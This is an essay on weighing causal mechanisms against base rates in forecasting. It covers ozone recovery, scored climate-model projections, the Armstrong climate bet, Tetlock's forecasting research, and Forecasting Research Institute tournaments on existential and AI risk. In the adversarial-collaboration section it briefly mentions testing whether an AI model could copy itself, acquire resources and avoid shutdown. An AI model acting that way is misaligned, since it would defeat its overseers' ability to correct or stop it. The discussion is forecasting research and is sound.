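A legal use of these chemicals may matter more. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that this figure was too low. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the study put the leakage at about 3.6%, and that such use grew by 163%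 between 2000 and 2024, when people had expected it to fall. At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven).

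## Checking a mechanism before giving it weight

The famine forecasts and the ozone warning each came with a chain of causes, and people had to judge those chains before the results were in. Six checks, in this order, help to show how much weight a mechanism deserves:

1. Write out every link between present conditions and the predicted harm, in words definite enough to be wrong.
2. Ask which links someone has observed separately. Chemists found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere years before anyone reported the ozone hole.
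3. Look for missing responses and feedbacks, like those that made Ehrlich's forecast too gloomy and the early ozone forecasts too hopeful.
4. Derive a near-term prediction that could fail, preferably one that rival explanations contradict.
5. Look for independent lines of evidence, from different instruments, methods and people.
6. Find the link at which experts disagree, because new evidence is usually most useful there.

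Global warming makes a good example, because its links differ so much in quality:

| Link | Evidence | Disagreement among experts |
|---|---|---|
| People burn fossil fuels, and carbon dioxide in the air rises | Continuous measurements since 1958 | Hardly any about the past, plenty about future emissions |
| Carbon dioxide absorbs heat on its way to space | Laboratory measurements since 1859 | None worth mentioning |
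| The Earth's surface warms | Thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements | How much, mainly because of clouds |
| The warming does serious harm | Observed for some effects, such as heatwaves and damage to coral | How much, especially at higher temperatures |
| People do not cut emissions or adapt in time | Their behaviour so far | Wide |

The fourth check worked well here. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. The stratosphere has cooled, which a brighter sun can't explain, though ozone loss accounts for part of it.

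The fifth check can use the satellite temperature record of the lower atmosphere from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), which Roy Spencer, a persistent critic of climate models, helps maintain. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for December, 2025* (Spencer, 2026) reports warming of 0.16°C per decade since 1979. The record uses different instruments from ground thermometers, and Spencer is unlikely to be biased in favor of the models.

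### Multiplying the links

Suppose a mechanism has five steps, each with an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. So someone can think every step is likely and still have good reason to expect the mechanism to fail.

The chain's probability is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each link. If each of the five links has a 90% chance, the chain has a 59% chance, and at 70% per link it has a 17% chance. Two people who differ by these 20 percentage points on each link therefore differ by a factor of about three and a half on the conclusion.

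A chain can't be more probable than its least likely link. If four links each have a 95% chance and a fifth has a 20% chance, the whole chain has a 16% chance. Even if the four likely links were certain, the total would rise only to 20%, which is why the sixth check is worth doing.

Each figure must be the chance that a link holds *if all the earlier links have held*. If the five figures of 80% were instead estimated without regard to the other links, the chance that all five hold could be anything from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if the links always all held or all failed, and 0% if some link, not always the same one, failed every time.

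### Vivid stories

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because relations break off whenever both events happen. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

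The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the story felt more plausible even though the extra condition made it less probable. In the same way, a doomsday scenario with named countries, dates and a plot feels more plausible than a bare statement of its outcome. The remedy is to estimate the probability of the outcome alone first, then check each step of the story for any that are there only because the plot needs them.

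### Too many stages

The opposite error is to split a claim into so many steps that it looks almost impossible. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Since 0.5⁶ is 1.6%, Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%.

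Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The events along the way are better evidence about Silver's forecast. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

A candidate who survives heightened scrutiny and wins early primaries is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later stages should go up. With invented figures of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% for the successive stages, his overall chance comes to 13%, about eight times Silver's answer. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* describes an analysis by Yaneer and Taeer Bar-Yam that also traced the error to the dependence between the hurdles.

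Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's point that a forecaster has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage happened. Yudkowsky adds that people dislike giving probabilities near 100%, even to stages that deserve them, so every extra stage lowers the total estimate. They also forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. If two independent chains of events each have a 33% chance of leading to a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 55%.

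Yudkowsky also accused Kaufman of the fallacy, for his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. If so, multiplying them was valid, since the formula is exact when the inputs are right. It is also a mistake to dismiss a low estimate just because it has many stages.

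Adding up alternative routes to disaster can overstate the risk. Someone who lists ten routes and gives each a 10% chance by default gets a 65% chance of disaster overall, if the routes are independent. Usually they aren't, because one effective safeguard might block several of them.

A useful test is to calculate the probability of the safe outcome in the same way. If the links leading to disaster multiply to 33%, and the steps needed to avoid it (someone notices the danger, finds a remedy and applies it in time) multiply to 30%, the total is only 63%. The two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so at least one of the chains omits routes to its outcome or includes probabilities that are too low.

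### Seventeen climate projections

Few mechanisms have produced forecasts for long enough to score. The most thoroughly scored forecasts are projections of global warming. For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for models published between 1970 and 2007 that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide. They compared 17 projections with measured temperatures up to 2017 or the projection's last year, whichever came first. They left the 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of data were too few.

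They counted a projection as a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections matched, four overestimated the warming, and three underestimated it.

A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used the *forcing*, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other causes, in watts per square metre. They calculated:

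warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Dividing warming by forcing and multiplying by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, gives the warming implied for a doubling. If a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.5, the result is 2.2°C. If the world then warmed by only 0.6°C because the forcing was only 1.0, the result is still 2.2°C, so the model had the right physics and its projection was too high because of a wrong guess about emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations.

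The best-known case is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. (He is not the Hansen who studied false alarms with Tickner.) The middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, which include CFCs. Part of the overestimate therefore arose because the scenario did not anticipate that governments would restrict CFCs. After correcting for the forcing, the projected warming was still about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). This counts as a match because of the uncertainty in the measurements.

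In a comment below Gavin Schmidt (2019), *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Schmidt, a co-author of the study, had argued in the post that emissions depend on society and not on physics. Both points are fair. The score of 10 out of 17 is the relevant one for how hot the world will be, and 14 out of 17 for what a given amount of emissions will do.

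A correction after the fact can rescue failed forecasts, so it is reassuring that this one also counted against some projections. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the temperature nearly right but failed after the correction, because it assumed too sensitive a climate and too small a forcing. Three others from the 1970s had milder versions of the same two errors, which happened to cancel.

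A wide confidence interval makes a match easier, so Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than a forecast of no change scores 0. The 17 projections averaged 0.69, and the worst scored 0.19. The scores of the 1970s projections are the most impressive, because scientists then thought that the world had been cooling for decades, and extending that trend would have wrongly predicted more cooling.

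The 17 forecasts are not independent tests, because they share much of their physics, cover overlapping periods, and can be compared with only one Earth. So 14 out of 17 isn't an 82% success rate for climate forecasts in general. The scorers were climate scientists with an interest in the result, though they published their data and code.

### Newer models and the heat of 2026

In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather compared the last three generations of models with temperatures up to late 2025. The generation from about 2004 matched the warming since 1970 almost exactly. The generation from about 2011 overestimated it by roughly 10% on average, and the one from about 2020 by 23%, because some of its models were far too sensitive. These are weaker tests than those of the old projections, because the modellers already knew most of the temperatures since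 1970.

Over the last 15 years, by contrast, the world warmed at about 0.4°C per decade, faster than most of the older models projected. Hausfather thinks that natural variation explains part of the faster warming and that it is too early to say how much of it will last. Hansen's middle scenario now looks more accurate than it did. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives a trend since 1984 of 0.29°C per decade for the scenario and 0.23°C for the real world, an overestimate of about 26%.

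Critics have found larger errors elsewhere. Spencer reports in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* that all 39 models examined show more warming high above the tropics than balloons or satellites have measured. The models still do well on average surface temperature, but this is a good reason not to assume that everything else they calculate is as accurate.

*World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports preliminary figures from Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, showing that November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. No earlier month had been as much as 2°C above that average. A very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, added to the heat. A single month proves little about climate models, just as one season's ozone hole proved little about the Montreal Protocol.

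The year also provides a current example of the fourth check. In June, *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) predicted a record on the grounds that the climate is more sensitive than most scientists think. Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (Hausfather, 2026) put the chance of a record at about 32%. In early November, before that month's heat, Copernicus put the chance of at least equalling 2024 at 20%, according to *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

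Suppose a record year was 90% likely under Hansen's theory and 32% likely under the usual view. A record would then have a likelihood ratio of 90 / 32, or 2.8, and would raise a 50% belief in the theory to 74%. A year without a record would have a ratio of 10 / 68 and would lower that belief to 13%. The prediction is therefore worth making, but a record year wouldn't settle the question, because El Niño can produce one even if the theory is wrong.

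### The bet that Al Gore declined

In 2007 Scott Armstrong, the forecasting researcher who graded 26 environmental alarms with Kesten Green, offered a $10,000 bet to Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner. Armstrong would forecast no change and Gore could pick the forecast of any climate model, but Gore declined.

Armstrong's forecast was a very pure outside view, since it used past temperatures and ignored their causes. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, argued that temperatures vary irregularly over every period, so any model should first have to beat a forecast of no change. This demand is sensible and much the same as the one behind the skill scores of Hausfather and colleagues.

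Armstrong ran the contest without Gore, from 2008 to 2017. He assigned Gore's side a forecast of 3°C of warming per century, which he attributed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Both forecasts started from the 2007 temperature, and each month the one closer to the UAH satellite figure won. Armstrong wrote that he had put his chance of winning at slightly under 70%, and that after five years he was ahead in 40 of the 60 months.

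In January 2018 Armstrong declared victory. Fox News reported that the no-change forecast had been closer in more months over the decade, although the warming forecast had done better in the last two years. He dismissed those two years as an anomaly and said it was unscientific to judge a forecast by where it happened to end.

The critics' most important complaint was about the rate. Schmidt (2021), in *Don't climate bet against the house*, pointed out that the IPCC had projected 0.3°C per decade in 1990, but that by 2007 its forecasts were much closer to 0.2°C. The difference is decisive because the long-term trend in the satellite record is 0.16°C per decade, about halfway between 0 and 0.3. Even if warming had continued at that rate, each side would have had a close to even chance of winning the contest. Against a forecast of 0.2°C, a forecast of no change should have lost clearly.

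The scoring also gave a lot of weight to noise. After one year the two forecasts were only 0.03°C apart, far less than temperatures vary from month to month, yet an early win counted as much as a late one. Green and colleagues prefer to add up the errors, ignoring signs, and divide one forecast's total by the other's. This takes the size of each error into account, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose temperatures stay 0.1°C below the starting value for seven years and then jump to 0.3°C above it for three:

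| | No change | Warming of 0.3°C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Years won | 7 | 3 |
| Total error | 1.60°C | 1.63°C |

No change wins by both measures, though the fitted trend over the ten years is 0.5°C per decade, well above the warming forecast.

Something similar happened in the real contest. HotWhopper (2018), a blog critical of Armstrong, gives the satellite trend for the decade as 4.48°C per century, faster than the forecast that supposedly lost. Moyhu (2018), another critic, noted that Armstrong's side had published a trend of only 1.53°C per century and appeared to have miscalculated it by a factor of three. The higher figure doesn't deserve much weight either, because the decade began with a cool spell in the Pacific and ended soon after a strong El Niño.

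A post on Daily Kos argued that the warming forecast would have won if its line had crossed the no-change line in the middle of the decade instead of at the start. This argument is less convincing because nobody in 2007 could have known where to put the middle. Starting both forecasts from an average of several earlier years would have been fairer.

Ten years was too short a test for such noisy data. Green and colleagues ran a longer test, but it had a different flaw. They applied the IPCC's rate of 0.3°C per decade to the years 1851 to 1975 and found errors more than seven times as large as those of a no-change forecast. The IPCC had projected that rate for the emissions of the late twentieth century and after, so these errors don't count against its forecast. From 1992 to 2008, the period the forecast was meant for, its errors ranged from 16% smaller than those of the no-change forecast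 to 82% larger, depending on the data and the starting years.

They also forecast that every year of this century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. That forecast has failed, since 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than 2008.

Comparing decades removes most of the noise. Two bloggers, Dana Nuccitelli and Rob Honeycutt, bet that 2011–2020 would be warmer than 2001–2010, and Schmidt reports that they won. In a simpler bet, Roger Cohen, a retired oil executive, wagered $5,000 that 2017 would be cooler than 2007. HuffPost reports that he conceded before the bet ended.

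### Which links have earned trust

The climate record supports the fairly narrow claim that scientists can forecast roughly how much the surface will warm for a given rise in greenhouse gases. It does not test how much harm will follow. Gore warned in 2007 that the world might pass "tipping points" within as little as ten years, making irretrievable damage unavoidable. Armstrong said in 2018 that this had not happened, but his bet was about temperature, and a point of no return could pass without anyone noticing.

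Even within the 17 projections, the predictions of physical effects were more accurate than the predictions of human behaviour. Most of the modellers overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Human behaviour is harder to predict than the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which has not changed since 1970, because governments, companies and consumers change what they do, sometimes in response to the forecast itself.

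Having a mechanism doesn't make a warning as credible as climate physics if the warning depends on how institutions will behave or on a technology nobody has built yet. The steps in its mechanism need their own measurements, and the people making the warning should have a record of forecasts that could have failed but didn't. This need not take fifty years, since researchers had tested the first steps of the ozone mechanism within two years.

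## What forecasting research shows about starting from base rates

Climate scientists waited decades before their predictions could be scored fairly. Researchers who study forecasting can learn faster, because they ask many people questions that will soon have answers and then compare the methods people used. Starting from a base rate usually helps on the questions they have scored, but few of those questions resemble a doomsday warning.

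### Late assignments and costly railways

People can know a base rate and still not use it. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. In the group that only made a prediction, 29% finished by the time they predicted. A second group first recalled how long earlier assignments had taken, and 38% finished on time. A third group also had to explain how that experience applied to the new assignment, and 60% finished on time.

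The best-known evidence from real projects is a 2002 study by the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, which compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28%, and for railways it was 45%. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years, so planners were evidently not learning from past overruns.

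Flyvbjerg proposed using the whole spread of past overruns, not just the average. In 2004 he helped the British government turn such records into standard corrections. Rail planners would need to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The 57% correction raised the basic estimate for a tram line in Edinburgh from £255 million to £400 million.

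An average can hide the cases that matter most. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier found in 2011 that 1,471 computing projects had overrun their budgets by 27% on average. But one project in six overran by about 200%, so the rest, taken together, came in close to budget. Schedules are no more reliable than budgets. In Flyvbjerg's later collection of more than 16,000 projects, only 8.5% met both their cost and time targets.

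This is strong evidence for the outside view when there are hundreds of similar cases and the errors mostly go in one direction, but doomsday warnings seldom meet either condition.

### Tetlock's political experts

Over about twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, such as whether a country's government would fall or its defence spending would rise. He published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. LeCompte's review, which has the same title, gives the main finding that the experts barely did better than if they had given every outcome the same probability. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat the experts, and formal statistical models beat them by more.

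The experts who did better differed from the rest mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained events with one big theory, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and readily criticised their own. The foxes were consistently more accurate. Hedgehogs predicted too much change and did worst when making long-range forecasts in their own specialty. A doomsday warning that rests on a single theory therefore closely resembles the forecasts that failed in Tetlock's study.

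Hedgehogs could reply that they had overpredicted on purpose because a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to penalise false alarms less, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it.

He also found that when experts imagined detailed scenarios for Canada's future, the probabilities they gave the various possibilities added up to more than 100%. The foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs because they could see how almost anything might happen. Open-minded forecasters can still be swayed by a vivid story, so they need to check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

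### Training people to use comparison classes

Tetlock's study measured differences between people but did not show that anyone could improve. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, which he led with Barbara Mellers, tested whether people could improve, using tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections, wars and treaties. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Mellers and colleagues, analyses more than 150,000 forecasts from the first two years, made by 743 people about 199 events.

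The project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives 75% to the outcome that occurs and 25% to the only alternative scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training. Some learned to reason with probabilities, which included looking for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), and others learned to build scenarios. Both groups forecast more accurately than volunteers with no training, and the probability group was the most accurate. This is close to a direct comparison of the outside view and the inside view, though each course also taught several other things.

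The researchers then developed guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. The others included updating often, averaging different estimates and reviewing past mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training in these guidelines took less than an hour and, in each of four years, improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with no training.

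That gain is real but modest. Suppose an untrained forecaster averages 0.40, the score from always giving 55% to the correct one of two answers. A 10% improvement lowers that to 0.36, the score from always giving about 58%.

The improvement also came from the training as a whole, so the experiments support teaching people to start with a base rate but don't show how much that step contributed. Forecasters who reported using comparison classes tended to do better than others, but they had chosen to use them, and they may have been better forecasters anyway or had easier questions. Chang and colleagues said that later work should find out which parts of the training help.

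### How far the results extend

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns political events zero to two years ahead. In one large competition, the average question was open for 214 days. The questions also covered familiar kinds of events, such as elections and broken ceasefires, which happen often enough that a forecaster can usually find a base rate.

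Quick feedback also helps people become good forecasters. Members of the Good Judgment Project explain in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* that skill develops only with practice and in a fairly stable environment. Their forecasters received a score as each question closed. Nobody can practise this way on human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments don't suit the subject, because accuracy scores arrive slowly and near-term events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

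There is a little evidence for longer periods. Tetlock and others scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow changes, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, over as much as 25 years. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, on at least some types of question experts were still more accurate than someone who merely extended the base rate, though much less accurate than they were over two years. So knowledge of causes can make a forecast more accurate than the base rate alone, even over decades.

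In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined old forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs. They also studied five famous predictions in detail and concluded that explicit models did better than expert judgement alone, because other people can check a model's assumptions and correct them. Five hand-picked cases can't prove this, but it fits Tetlock's finding that formal models beat the political experts.

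### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, tried to extend these methods to the largest dangers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate or catastrophic risk in general.

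The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams from both groups.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts.

A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The table combines the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the medians for AI from a later summary by Hadshar. The expert figures come from specialists in each question's subject.

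| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is rather than about any particular mechanism.

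We can check the superforecasters' forecast for extinction from natural causes against a base rate. Their median was 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year over 78 years. That is consistent with the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the age of the genus *Homo*. We can't check the AI figures of 0.38% and 3% this way, because neither comes from a count of past cases.

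It is also hard to get reliable estimates of such small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public similar questions, their estimates were about a million times lower if the question asked for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of a percentage. A staff member thought that this affected the tournament's forecasters less, but nobody had tested it on them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The ratio between the two groups' estimates may therefore be more informative than either estimate.

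The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates they rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's answers. Participants who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters got their better scores by predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they already knew one another's views. If so, the link between good scores and low estimates does little to support the sceptics.

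The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers had offered money for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Participants also offered more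 ordinary explanations: some were tired after months of work by the time the two groups met, and the discussion was optional.

### Scoring the near-term forecasts

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of those 38, the clearest errors were about AI. Both groups had underestimated its progress, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

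| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four tests all measure how quickly similar AI models improved, so they are closer to copies of one test than to independent tests. Counting them as one, using the averages, gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying their ratios would give about 65, but that would be right only if the tests were independent.

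The experts had no such advantage on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result therefore supports base rates as a default, but it is little evidence about cases where a large change is coming. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, enough to do somewhat better than the no-change rule but not better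 than the trend rule.

The organisers had also hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term fears to trust, but people with accurate near-term forecasts were about as worried about extinction as people with inaccurate ones, and all the correlations were close to zero. So superforecasters can't cite their record on these questions to support their low estimates of extinction risk, nor can the experts cite their smaller errors on AI tests to support their high ones. Better evidence may come in 2030, when the next group of questions closes.

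### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps the two sides had not talked enough. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, wrote, and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

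The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall came from outside events, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their figures said that governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

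Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the near future don't explain it either. The participants looked for questions that would close by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' own figures implied that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

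This is partly arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that figure to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics said a positive result from the testers would raise their median tenfold, to 1%, but they put the chance of such a result at 1%, while the worried group put it at 25%.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until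 2450.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about base rates. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. They distrusted long theoretical arguments, and one cited Y2K as a warning against them. The worried participants often said that base rates are a poor guide to something so new. But they also had their own reference class, the arrival of a more intelligent species. The arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of other species, such as large mammals on most continents. One worried participant lowered a forecast after learning more about how often this had happened.

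So the two sides disagreed about which reference class to use, as well as about whether to rely on a record or a mechanism. Each picked the class that made its own conclusion look normal, then asked the other for extraordinary evidence. Each also described the chain of events so that its own conclusion seemed the default. Sceptics said that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants said that many things must go right for it to survive.

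A reader of the institute's summary argued that the sceptics' record should settle the matter. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader said, so if intelligent people who have forecast well in the past find one unconvincing, that is strong evidence against it. This argument has some force, especially because the superforecasters had less reason to be attached to their answer. But they had earned their record mostly on short questions, and several of the worried participants had good records on such questions too. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to supply a theory, while someone who expects no break can just point to the past. So people may prefer theory because of the position they are defending, rather than the other way round.

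The project had only 22 participants. The institute picked them because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the worried ones. The project can therefore show why these people disagreed, but not how common their reasons are.

### The forecasts of 2026

Events have changed forecasters' views more than discussion did. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, describes the panel's April and May survey. The panel had first rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average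 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months.

The panel also forecast when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts did on long software tasks, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress than experts on AI tests. The narrower gap doesn't mean that the two groups now agree about extinction, because the panel did not have the same members as the tournament and its questions were about AI's abilities and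 effects.

Even the new forecasts soon looked cautious. Survey respondents forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

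## Combining record and mechanism, and deciding whether to act

Forecasters who disagree about whether to start from a record or a mechanism can put both into one calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set it out for the opposite of a doomsday warning, a scientific report that finds a disaster almost impossible. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and arguments that look watertight have hidden flaws much more often than that. The full probability therefore has two parts:

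P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means the catastrophe happens, A means the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

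Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument has the reverse effect on a very high estimate, lowering it. The formula therefore also applies to doomsday warnings.

### A worked example

Suppose that the risk of disaster is 50% if a warning's argument is sound and 1% if it isn't, because the disaster might come about in some other way. The record of similar warnings sets the starting value of P(A). If that is 10%, the total is:

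0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.059, or 5.9%

A record usually counts the warnings that came true rather than the arguments that were sound, so we have to work out the starting value of P(A). If 5.9% of similar warnings came true, P(A) should be 10%, because the total then matches the record. Using 5.9% as P(A) would give a total of 3.9%, which is lower than the record.

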